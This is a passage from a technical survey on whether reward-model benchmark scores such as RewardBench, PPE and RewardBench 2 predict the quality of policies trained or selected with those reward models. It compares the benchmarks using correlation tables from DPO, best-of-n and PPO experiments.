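| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 90.4 | 1189 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 1173 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 1200 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 1204 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 84.8 | 1209 |

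The three reward models that scored highest on RewardBench produced no gain, while the three that scored lowest clearly helped. The Pearson correlation across the eight models with scores is about −0.9. Removing Athene-RM-8B barely changes it, so this result, unlike PPE's positive one, doesn't depend on the Athene family. Even if Athene-RM-70B had scored 95, the correlation across all nine would still be about −0.4.

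Nemotron-4-340B-Reward ranked first in Klu's copy of the leaderboard. A developer who followed that ranking would have run a 340-billion-parameter model to label the data and ended up with a policy no better than the one they started with. Using Athene-RM-8B instead would have gained 31 points with a fraction of the compute.

Arena users' preference for long answers does little to explain the low score of Nemotron's policy. Nemotron may favor long answers less than Arena users do. In PPE's contests where the user preferred the shorter answer, it agreed with the user 62.7% of the time, more than any other reward model, compared with 55.8% for Athene-RM-70B. Its policy may therefore have lost votes by writing concise answers. But when Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, the policy scored 1170 and stayed near the bottom.

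The Skywork models are a slightly different case because they score differently from each other on PPE. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the lowest accuracy of the nine on the human votes and on four of the five tests with checkable answers, which fits its poor result. The smaller Skywork model has respectable scores on both kinds of data, and its overall PPE scores would have given a developer no reason to avoid it.

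ArmoRM ranked first on RewardBench when it came out, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). By September 2025 it had dropped to 24th, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was still sixth in the list in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). In the vote, the policy trained with ArmoRM had beaten the one trained with Skywork by 16 points.

Wang describes flaws in RewardBench that could partly explain why a higher benchmark score would go with a worse policy. In the mathematics items, the correct and incorrect answers present the final result in different formats, so a reward model can pick the right one without checking the mathematics. Many labels in one of the harder chat categories come from GPT-4, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments. The best score on the leaderboard rose from 86% in March 2024 to over 95% that December,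 and Wang thinks roughly 95% of the labels are correct, so further gains may be luck or overfitting. This doesn't prove that Nemotron or Skywork benefited from these flaws.

How the nine reward models were chosen probably matters too. Frick and colleagues picked models that already did well on RewardBench, and the eight known scores all lie between 84.8 and 93.8. A reward model with a score of 60 would presumably produce a poor policy, and including a few of those might well have made the correlation positive. The results show that RewardBench was a bad guide for choosing among its own top models, which is what most people use a leaderboard for, but they don't show that its scores are worthless.

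A reward model that ranks first on a benchmark can still be used to train a policy successfully, as NVIDIA's next reward model shows. *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* reports that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward ranked first on RewardBench with 94.1%. NVIDIA used it to train a policy with REINFORCE, an online reinforcement learning algorithm, and the policy scored 85 on Arena Hard, an automatic test of chat quality. Without policies trained on other reward models under the same conditions, it is unclear whether a lower-ranked one would have done as well.

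### How much depends on the setup

The experiment's main limitation is probably that DPO ran offline, on responses that all came from the starting policy before any training. If the reward model overrates a flaw that the starting policy rarely produces, that flaw hardly affects the training data, but PPO could make it more common with every round. A reward model could therefore look fine in this experiment and still fail badly under PPO.

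Conversely, offline DPO can hide the value of a decent reward model. *WildReward* compares offline and online DPO using the same starting policy and about 20,000 prompts. In the offline version, the reward model compared four responses per prompt from the starting policy, and DPO trained on the best and worst. In the online version, it compared eight fresh responses from the current policy. Averaged over six tests, the starting policy scored 58.1, the offline version 58.6, and the online version 62.6. Part of the difference may come from using eight responses instead of four. But both versions used the same reward model, and someone who saw only the offline result would have dismissed it. The paper recommends validating reward models with online DPO.

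The four reward models that produced no gain in Frick and colleagues' experiment may be bad, or they may be reasonable ones that needed fresher data. Offline DPO with Athene-RM-8B produced a gain of 31 points, so the method can work, but a null result from it is only weak evidence that a reward model is bad.

Another limitation is that most of the training prompts, all of PPE's human votes and the final judgments came from a single website. The paper states that the MMLU-Pro and MATH training questions don't overlap with PPE, but doesn't say whether the 7,000 Arena prompts do. Even without overlap, PPE was used to predict success with the same kind of users asking the same kinds of questions. That is a sensible target for a general chatbot, but the correlation may not carry over to models trained for medical advice or long programming tasks.

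Frick and colleagues warn that an online algorithm such as PPO may be more prone to overoptimization or "have different reward model requirements altogether". They say their results apply to the base model and algorithm they used, and they ask others to test different RLHF methods. They also regard leaked test items as a real possibility. They don't discuss their connection to Athene among their limitations.

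### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with PPO and human voters, or with a newer starting policy. The closest study is by Malik and colleagues, who ran PPO with 17 reward models but measured the policies on standard tests. They also caution that it is difficult to compare how well different benchmarks correlate with downstream results, because the correlations depend on the downstream tasks chosen. PPE's 0.77 therefore can't be compared directly with another benchmark's correlation.

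*WildReward* offers a very small independent check. It used both its own reward model and ArmoRM for online DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ArmoRM has the higher RewardBench score, 90.4 against 86.0 for the 8B version of WildReward, but the lower accuracy on PPE's human votes, 60.6% against 62.5%. The policy trained with WildReward scored higher, 62.6 against 60.4. PPE therefore ranked the two reward models in the same order as their policies and RewardBench did not, this time with online training. This is only one pair of reward models, and the researchers had an interest in their own model winning.

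Newer reward models score well above the range that the experiment covered. The nine it tested had accuracies between 56.6% and 66.6% on the human votes, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 77.3% for one 8B model and 79.8% for an experimental version trained on more data. If the relationship stayed linear, these would train far better policies than Athene-RM-70B did, but nobody has collected votes to check. Wang warns that PPE might not be hard to overfit, since anyone can generate answers to its five public tests, check them automatically and train on the results. RewardBench's scores also kept rising after they had stopped identifying the better reward models, and people noticed this only after a training experiment.

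## Checking a benchmark against best-of-n selection

Frick and colleagues were limited to nine training runs. A best-of-n study can include a hundred or more reward models because they only choose among existing responses, which requires no training runs. But it tests only selection, and a reward model that selects well may still be a poor target for training.

### One pool of responses for every reward model

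The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix a policy and a set of prompts whose answers can be graded, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. Sample several responses to each prompt, once.
2. Have every reward model score the same responses.
3. For each prompt, take the response the reward model scores highest and look up its grade. The average grade is that reward model's downstream outcome.
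4. Correlate the outcomes with the benchmark scores.

Generating and grading the responses takes the same amount of work no matter how many reward models are compared. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grading the whole pool in advance as standard practice, since adding a reward model then requires no new labels. With 1,000 prompts and 16 responses to each, a study needs 16,000 grades whether it compares 2 reward models or 200.

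Scoring also takes little compute. RewardBench 2 contains more than 7,000 responses, and Malik and colleagues report that an average reward model with 8 billion parameters scores them all in about eight minutes. At that speed, scoring 16,000 responses of similar length would take under 20 minutes, and 113 such reward models would need about a day and a half on the same hardware.

Sharing the pool also makes the comparison more precise. If the policy produces 16 bad answers to a prompt, every reward model's outcome is hurt equally. The outcomes of two reward models can differ only on prompts where they select different responses.

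### Estimating best-of-n quality from a larger pool

Best-of-n quality is an average over random sets of n responses, so one set per prompt gives a noisy estimate. Sampling many separate sets would reduce the noise, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this very wasteful because it reuses nothing between different values of n. The usual alternative, from *WebGPT* (2021), is to sample one pool of N responses, with N at least as large as n, and average over every possible set of n within the pool.

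Nobody has to list the sets. Sort the pool by reward from lowest to highest, and let $g_{(i)}$ be the grade of the response at rank $i$. That response wins a set when the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ responses below it, which can happen in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ ways. The estimate for one prompt is therefore

$$\hat{q}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; g_{(i)}$$

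and the study averages it over prompts. It is unbiased because any n members of a random pool are themselves a random sample of n responses.

Four responses, each graded out of ten, form six possible pairs when n = 2. The lowest-ranked response never wins, the second-lowest wins one pair, the third-lowest wins two and the top one wins three.

| Rank by reward | Grade | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
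|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (highest) | 6 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimated quality** | | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.75 | 6.0 |

For n = 2 the estimate is (8 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 6)/6 = 6.0, half a point better than a random choice. A reward model that ranked all four correctly would get (5 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 8)/6, or about 6.8.

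When n equals N, there is only one set, so the formula reduces to the grade of the response the reward model scores highest. Malik and colleagues set both to 16. A pool of 64 would have given steadier estimates of the same best-of-16 quality, because the top response would carry only 25% of the weight and the next two 19% and 14%. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) used a pool of 64 to test reward models for images and text.

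Some reward models give several responses the same score, which is common when a language model rates responses from 1 to 10. According to *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), if $E$ responses score at most some value and $L$ score strictly less, then $\binom{E}{n} - \binom{L}{n}$ sets of $n$ responses have that value as their maximum. The tied responses share those sets equally. If the top two responses in the table were tied, they would share five of the six pairs and get a weight of 5/12 each.

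The grade has to come from something other than the reward model under test. A result in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) shows why, although the paper uses it for another purpose. If a response's grade is its rank by reward divided by N + 1, and there are no ties, the expected grade of the selected response is exactly n/(n + 1) for any pool size N. At n = 16, every reward model would have an expected grade of 16/17, even one that assigned scores at random.

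A subtler problem arises when one noisy judge both picks the winner and grades it, because a response that scores high by luck is more likely to win and is then graded on the same lucky score. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) consider a judge that has scored each response K times independently. They prove that these scores alone allow an unbiased estimate for selection with J scores per response only if J is smaller than K. In practice, evaluators can select with some of the scores and keep another for grading.

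A separate grader can still overrate the selected answers. *WebGPT* used a second reward model as the grader, trained on different data from the one that selected the answers. The grader's scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but they were expected to become too optimistic at larger n, once selection began to favor answers that the grader also overrated.

### RewardBench 2 and 113 reward models

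Malik and colleagues ran the largest check of this kind. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, a reward model wins an item by scoring one correct response above three wrong ones:

- Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether it notices invented or mistaken facts.
- Precise instruction following (160) uses constraints such as avoiding the letter "u", which a program can verify.
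- Math (183) covers questions from school geometry to college chemistry, and the researchers checked every item by hand.
- Safety (450) tests whether it prefers the right decision to comply or refuse.
- Focus (495) sets a relevant answer against answers to slightly different questions.

The sixth domain, Ties, has 102 prompts that each have many correct answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

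The best-of-n test used Tulu 3 8B SFT as its policy, an open model trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on preference data. The model generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations: GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval+ (programming), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), IFEval (verifiable instructions), PopQA (factual questions) and AlpacaEval 2 (chat).

Across the 113 reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 and the average result on the seven tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. Averaging removes some of each test's noise and peculiarities, so the correlation with any single test can be much lower.

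Malik and colleagues released the study in June 2025, and the machine learning conference ICLR published it in 2026. The number of reward models, the 16 candidates and the 0.87 are the same in both versions. One ICLR listing uses the title *RewardEval* for the same benchmark.

The Factuality domain best predicted the overall results. Malik and colleagues find this encouraging because spotting false statements is useful in many kinds of task. The Math domain predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ particularly well, so the Math score is a better starting point than the average when choosing a reward model for mathematics or code.

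IFEval and PopQA had weaker correlations with both the benchmark and the other five tests, so Malik and colleagues conclude that they depend on skills more separate from those the other tests measure. That is plausible, but PopQA's weaker correlations may have a simpler cause. A small model's 16 answers to a question about an obscure fact are often all right or all wrong, and either way the best reward model can do no better than the worst. The Focus and Ties domains were also poor predictors, because none of the seven tests directly measures what they cover.

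The choice of policy probably helped the result. Malik and colleagues also tried Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but more of these models' 16 answers were correct, so selection made less difference and results on the seven tests stopped correlating with one another. If a policy is right 95% of the time, for example, random selection scores 95 and perfect selection at most 100, which leaves five points to separate 113 reward models. The 0.87 therefore comes from a policy chosen because its scores depended on which answer was selected. Anyone repeating the check with a 2026 policy would need much harder prompts to get a comparable signal.

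### Other benchmarks on the same reward models

Malik and colleagues published best-of-16 results and scores on five benchmarks for 17 reward models they had trained. Besides the benchmarks already described, they used RM-Bench, which reuses RewardBench's prompts and varies the style and length of the answers. They deliberately made three of the models worse by training them on preferences with reversed labels. The correlations and regrets below are calculated from the published scores.

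| Benchmark | Correlation, all 17 | Correlation without the three spoiled models | Selection regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.7 or 2.8 (two models tie for first) |
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0 |
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 | 1.7 |

Every benchmark looks excellent when all 17 reward models are included, but recognizing a reward model trained on reversed labels is easy. The second column is closer to a choice a developer might face.

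RewardBench's correlation drops the most, largely because of two reward models. Malik and colleagues trained them only on the Skywork preference data, which was curated to produce high scores on existing benchmarks. The two models score 87 and 88 on RewardBench but only 49 and 50 in best-of-16 selection. Six other unspoiled reward models use the same base, Tulu 3 8B SFT, but were trained only on the Tulu project's preference data. Five of the six do better in best-of-16 selection, despite lower RewardBench scores of 76 to 79. Without the two Skywork models, RewardBench's correlation rises from 0.43 to 0.80.

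RewardBench 2 has a lower correlation than PPE or RM-Bench in the second column, but its regret is zero because its top scorer was also the best selector of the 17. The human votes in PPE have the highest correlation and the largest regret. Fourteen reward models from one laboratory can't establish which benchmark is better, and a different sample might well reverse the order. But they do show that the 0.87 is not evidence that RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n better than the other benchmarks. Even the top three selectors in best-of-16 produced weak policies when used for training with PPO.

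### When the benchmark resembles the outcome

A RewardBench 2 item is a small best-of-n problem with four candidates, compared with 16 in the downstream test. If a benchmark with this format also uses prompts and responses similar to those in the downstream test, it will correlate with best-of-n almost by construction.

In the extreme case, one half of MATH would be the benchmark and best-of-16 would run on the other half. The correlation would be very high, but it would mostly measure whether reward models perform consistently on MATH. PPE's checkable answers come fairly close to this, because they include MATH and IFEval, two of the seven tests in Malik and colleagues' study. This overlap could account for some of the 0.85 in the table. It can't explain all of it, because the human votes did just as well with different prompts and a different grading method.

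Two earlier benchmarks also moved toward the best-of-n format. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued that existing evaluations covered too few situations and poorly reflected how developers use reward models. Their benchmark covers more than 49 real-world scenarios with both pairs and best-of-n items, and they report that its results correlate positively with those on downstream alignment tasks. The prompts come from public chat logs, and a language model judged which responses were better. RewardMATH (2024) also compares several responses at once but covers only mathematics. According to Malik and colleagues' comparison, neither benchmark uses unseen prompts.

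About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unreleased questions from real users. Malik and colleagues compared the benchmark's prompts with twenty widely used tests and made sure that none overlapped. A high correlation between benchmark and downstream scores therefore cannot be due to the same questions appearing in both. These precautions also make it less likely that a reward model does well on both because it saw the test questions during training.

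Even with unseen prompts, the benchmark and best-of-n selection both involve picking one response from a handful, mostly based on correctness. This similarity is an advantage for someone who plans to use best-of-n on similar tasks, because a benchmark should resemble the intended use. It becomes misleading when people cite the correlation between the two as evidence about RLHF.

RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 different language models, which could lower its correlation with best-of-n performance. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from the model family they are built on, and in the benchmark this bias can push a wrong response above a correct one. The bias has little opportunity to affect the choice in best-of-n, where every candidate comes from the same policy.

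Resemblance is also an issue for *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. It reports a significantly higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks have. The paper criticizes earlier studies for judging policies by generic standards, and a personalized assistant should be judged by what its user wants. But if the same personal criteria decide both the benchmark labels and the downstream grades, part of the advantage over general benchmarks comes from using the same criteria twice.

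### Better selection with a lower benchmark score

The clearest evidence against relying on benchmark scores for best-of-n comes from reward models that judge text about images. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where the relationship between benchmark accuracy and best-of-n accuracy fails. It also cites an earlier, more favorable result for language models acting as judges, whose accuracy on VL-RewardBench had a correlation above 0.9 with their best-of-n accuracy on one difficult test.

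Each reward model adds only a single linear layer to an existing vision-language model, whose weights stay unchanged. The layer is trained to score an accurate caption above a copy with a detail altered, such as the color of a fence. Two of these reward models, trained on different parts of the same data, scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main categories of one benchmark. They scored 72.0% and 78.4% at recognizing which of two answers described something absent from the image.

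Benchmark scores didn't predict which reward model would pick the right answer more often either. On VL-RewardBench, the reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.2% and the one built on a 2-billion-parameter model scored 66.9%. Both chose among 16 answers to each of 500 hard questions about photographs. When the answers came from the larger of two policies, the smaller reward model chose correctly 77.6% of the time and the larger one 74.0%. When they came from the smaller policy, the two reward models' accuracies were too close to tell apart.

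Li, Fan and colleagues then retrained the small reward model on 3,462 new pairs built from the policies' own responses, using automatic checks to sort the responses into right and wrong. For captions, the check was CHAIR, which detects mentions of objects that aren't in the photograph.

The retrained reward model chose captions with a hallucination rate 5.1 percentage points below that of the policy's default caption (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). The earlier reward models had chosen captions no better than the default. After retraining, accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell to 61.5%. The abstract's claim that scores fell on every reward benchmark is too strong, because in the paper's results the score on the reasoning part of another benchmark rose from 53.3% to 53.9%.

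The improvement may be narrow. CHAIR supplied the training labels for captions and also measured the outcome, so the reward model could have learned to favor captions that score well on CHAIR but are no more accurate in other ways. A version trained without examples from one of the two caption sets still reduced hallucinations on that set by 4.1 points, but that reduction was also measured with CHAIR. On question answering, the retrained reward model was no better at selecting answers than the earlier one built on the 8-billion-parameter model.

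These results are compatible with the 0.87 from Malik and colleagues, who compared 113 reward models of widely varying quality. Here, the VL-RewardBench scores lie within seven points of each other, and the models differ mainly in their training pairs. A benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones and still fail to rank models of similar quality. Li, Fan and colleagues suggest this is because the benchmark pairs contain other models' mistakes, while selection depends on recognizing the mistakes of one particular policy.

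They advise testing how well a reward model picks the best of several samples from the developer's own policy. This is feasible for a developer who plans to use best-of-n and can grade answers. A benchmark can narrow the choice to perhaps five reward models, and one graded pool of the policy's responses is enough to compare them all.

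## Checking a benchmark against reinforcement learning runs

Best-of-n can't show whether a reward model is still a good guide after training has pushed the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. To test that, Malik and colleagues trained 17 policies with PPO, each using a different reward model. Each run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU hours.

### Settings that can change the order

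A training run involves more decisions than best-of-n does, and most of them can affect which reward model comes out ahead.

The starting policy determines how much each test score can improve. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model already strong at mathematics and code, with six different reward models. Its score on WildBench, a chat test, rose from 72.8 to between 79.4 and 92.6. Its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell in every run, from 67.6 to between 58.3 and 67.2. A reward model can therefore rank well here partly because it does little damage to the policy's mathematics. Starting with a policy that is weak at mathematics would test whether the reward model can teach mathematics.

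The prompts used in a reinforcement learning run determine which of the reward model's judgments matter. A reward model that is bad at judging code does little harm in a run without coding prompts. A reward model may also judge less reliably if the run's prompts are unlike the ones it was trained on.

The algorithm matters because PPO uses the size of the scores and DPO only their order. Several newer studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and replaces each reward $r_i$ with

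$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose one reward model scores four responses 1, 2, 3 and 6, and another scores them 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05. GRPO turns both sets into −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, so the two reward models push the policy equally hard. In the PPO objective the second model's differences are a hundred times smaller, and the KL penalty could easily outweigh them.

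In GRPO, if every response in a group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing about quality from that prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which studies language models as judges for GRPO, therefore measures how often two responses in a group get identical rewards and how often the whole group does. Ranking accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show how often such ties will occur during training.

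Changing the KL penalty can reverse the ranking of two reward models. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, so a reward model's flaws further away have little effect. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further, which favors reward models that stay reliable there.

The main argument for tuning the training settings separately for each reward model is that developers would do some tuning anyway, so the results are closer to what they would get in practice. But separate tuning takes several runs per reward model, while shared settings take one, and the comparison is fair only if each reward model gets the same number of tuning runs.

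The last decision is which checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, should represent the run. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges that reason about two stories and then pick one. A larger judge compared the policies' stories to give each policy a rating much like an Arena score. The policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge had a rating of 542 at step 460. The policy trained with a fine-tuned version of that judge peaked at 803, higher than the other policy ever got, but had dropped to 501 by step 460. The fine-tuned judge therefore looks better if the study reports the best checkpoint, but worse if it reports the last one. The best checkpoint is closer to what a careful developer would deploy, but reporting it can favor lucky measurements.

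### Seventeen PPO runs from one starting policy

Malik and colleagues started every run from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which they had also used for best-of-n. They took the prompts from the Tulu 3 preference data and set the learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁷ and the KL coefficient to 0.05. They scored each policy by its average on nine tests from the Tulu 3 evaluation suite, using the best checkpoint over a variety of settings.

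The starting policy averages 54.1 on these tests. For comparison, Tulu 3 8B DPO averages 60.3. It was trained with DPO on the same preference data that Malik and colleagues used for many of their reward models.

The table lists all 17 reward models by benchmark score. "Tulu" and "Skywork" in the second column are two collections of preference data.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO |
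|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.1 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | 68.5 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 68.0 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | 64.9 | 59.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 60.1 |
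| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 59.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, reversed labels | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, reversed labels | 22.1 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, reversed labels | 6.1 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the third-worst policy. Across all 17 reward models, the Pearson correlation between benchmark score and policy score is still about 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 without the reward model in the bottom row.

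The benchmark does identify the worst reward models. The correlation is about 0.88 across the 12 reward models that remain after excluding the five with a different base model or only Skywork data. The three with reversed labels have the lowest benchmark scores and produce the worst policies, and the benchmark ranks these three correctly. The other nine score from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark, but their policies all score between 59.5 and 60.7. Among these nine, the correlation is −0.26, and the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score produced the best policy.

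The small differences among these nine policies may be noise. Two of the reward models, with scores of 60.0 and 58.9, have the same base model, data, learning rate and number of training epochs, so they presumably differ only in their random seed. Their policies are 0.8 points apart, which is two thirds of the full spread among the nine. The benchmark therefore separated bad reward models from adequate ones, but the study gives no reason to prefer the higher-scoring models among the adequate ones.

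An earlier sign of this came from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which compared the two algorithms across many datasets and also tried PPO with improved reward models and different training prompts. According to Malik and colleagues, who took their KL coefficient from that paper, it found that reward models with different benchmark accuracy did about equally well in PPO.

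The ceiling may come from the setup rather than the reward models. All nine policies levelled off at about the performance the starting policy had already reached through DPO on the same preference data. With a stronger starting policy, harder tests or longer training, differences between the reward models might reappear. Reporting the best checkpoint also narrows the differences, because it ignores any damage a weaker reward model does later in the run.

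### High scorers that trained poor policies

Five reward models scored between 65.8 and 72.6 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 58.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this to mismatches between the reward models and the PPO setup. Three of the reward models are built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy is Tulu 3 8B SFT. The other two have a matching base model but used only Skywork training data, so they had not been trained on prompts like the ones used in PPO.

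Malik and colleagues trained the reward models themselves, so we can compare pairs that differ in only one respect. With Tulu data, one epoch and the same learning rate, the Llama-based reward model led to a policy score of 56.4, and the two Tulu-based ones led to 59.5 and 60.3. With both datasets combined, the Llama-based models led to 54.5 and 55.8, and the Tulu-based one led to 60.4. The wrong base model therefore lowered the policy score by between 3 and 6 points, out of a possible gain of 6.6.

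The training prompts have a smaller and less certain effect. The reward model trained on Skywork data for one epoch led to a score of 58.5, 1.0 to 1.8 points below its counterparts with Tulu data. That gap is not much larger than the 0.8-point difference between two apparently identical setups.

Other benchmarks would not have revealed the problem either. The table gives correlations and regrets calculated from the published scores. The middle columns cover only the reward models without reversed labels, and the last column also excludes the five mismatched models.

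| Benchmark | Correlation with policy score, 14 reward models | Selection regret, 14 reward models | Selection regret, nine matched reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | −0.72 | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| PPE, checkable answers | −0.72 | 6.2 | 0.8 or 0.9 (tie) |
| RM-Bench | −0.72 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| RewardBench | −0.81 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| PPE, human votes | −0.29 | 1.2 or 4.3 (tie) | 1.2 |

Choosing the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score would have improved on the starting policy by 0.4 points, 6.2 points less than the best choice. Among the nine matched reward models, the choice of benchmark hardly matters because they all train about equally good policies.

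Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct score higher on benchmarks, so in this sample the mismatched models were also the ones with high scores. The negative correlations therefore don't mean that a high score is harmful in itself. A sample with mismatched models in the middle of the ranking would have produced a different correlation.

Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for the Llama-based reward models with a KL coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained. This rules out a slightly unsuitable penalty as the cause. But the check is narrow, because lowering the coefficient by that much has the same effect on the objective as multiplying all the rewards by about 1.5. It would not have corrected for scores that were five times too small or too large for the original coefficient.

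The runs also all start from the same policy. A follow-up could train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the same reward models. If the Llama-based reward models then did well and the Tulu-based ones did badly, that would be strong evidence for the mismatch explanation. If the Llama-based ones failed again, something else would have to be wrong with them as training targets.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, InternLM2-7B-Reward improved a Llama policy by 26 Arena points, even though the two models come from different families. However, that experiment used offline DPO, which may be less sensitive to such a mismatch than PPO.

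*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on generating preference data, reports a case that only partly fits the explanation. The paper compared two models for scoring a dataset that would be used to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with DPO. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did better on RewardBench 2 than a 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model acting as judge. But in early experiments, Skywork's scores led to significantly worse fine-tuned models, so the paper used the Qwen judge. A Llama-based reward model with a high benchmark score had again failed on a Tulu policy. However, Qwen is even less closely related to Tulu than Llama is, so distance between base models can't be the whole explanation.

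### Only models with the same tokenizer

Malik and colleagues tested only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy. A tokenizer splits text into the units a language model reads, and PPO is complicated to implement when the policy and the reward model split text differently. The restriction excluded their reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, one of which scored 73.3 on RewardBench 2, higher than any of the 17 in the PPO study.

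The mismatch they found is therefore between two fairly closely related models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. It is reasonable to expect bigger problems with unrelated models, but the study can't confirm this. Not every difference matters, since two of the successful reward models are built on Tulu 3 8B RL, a later stage in the same line as the policy, and they did about as well as those built on the policy itself.

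### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model using the top-ranked model's recipe, rather than download that model. This keeps the preference data and training settings the same but starts from a model in the policy's own lineage.

Training on both datasets for one epoch gave the Llama-based reward models benchmark scores of 72.6 and 72.1, while the same recipe applied to Tulu 3 8B SFT gave 68.0. A developer who chooses the Tulu-based model gives up about four points on the benchmark but gets a policy that scores 60.4 instead of 54.5 or 55.8. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 64 GPU hours per epoch, compared with 768 for the PPO run.

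The advice protects against a bad mismatch, but the PPO results don't show that a recipe from the top of the leaderboard is better than one from the middle. Among the matched reward models, the recipe with both datasets worked no better than several with lower benchmark scores.

### Benchmarks aimed at one kind of outcome

The nine-test average covers many skills. Some studies have found a closer relationship by matching a narrow benchmark to a narrow outcome.

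*RM-Bench* (2024) is an early example. Its hard accuracy measures how often a reward model scores the correct answer higher when the wrong one has the more attractive style. Reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat prompts tended to produce policies with better Arena-Hard-Auto scores, adjusted for length and formatting. This supports using hard accuracy to avoid reward models that train a policy to pad its answers. It is weaker evidence about the policy's mathematics or factual accuracy.

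A larger study, *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), introduces CARB, a ten-language benchmark in which reward models pick the culturally appropriate answer out of four. The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05. They then tested the policies on three multilingual benchmarks of cultural and regional knowledge.

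CARB scores explained over 60% of the variation in the policies' results (a correlation of at least 0.77). M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10%, which was not statistically significant. The reward models were built on various base models, so a benchmark can still predict results when a reward model's base differs from the policy's. GRPO may help because it puts the rewards for each prompt on a common scale.

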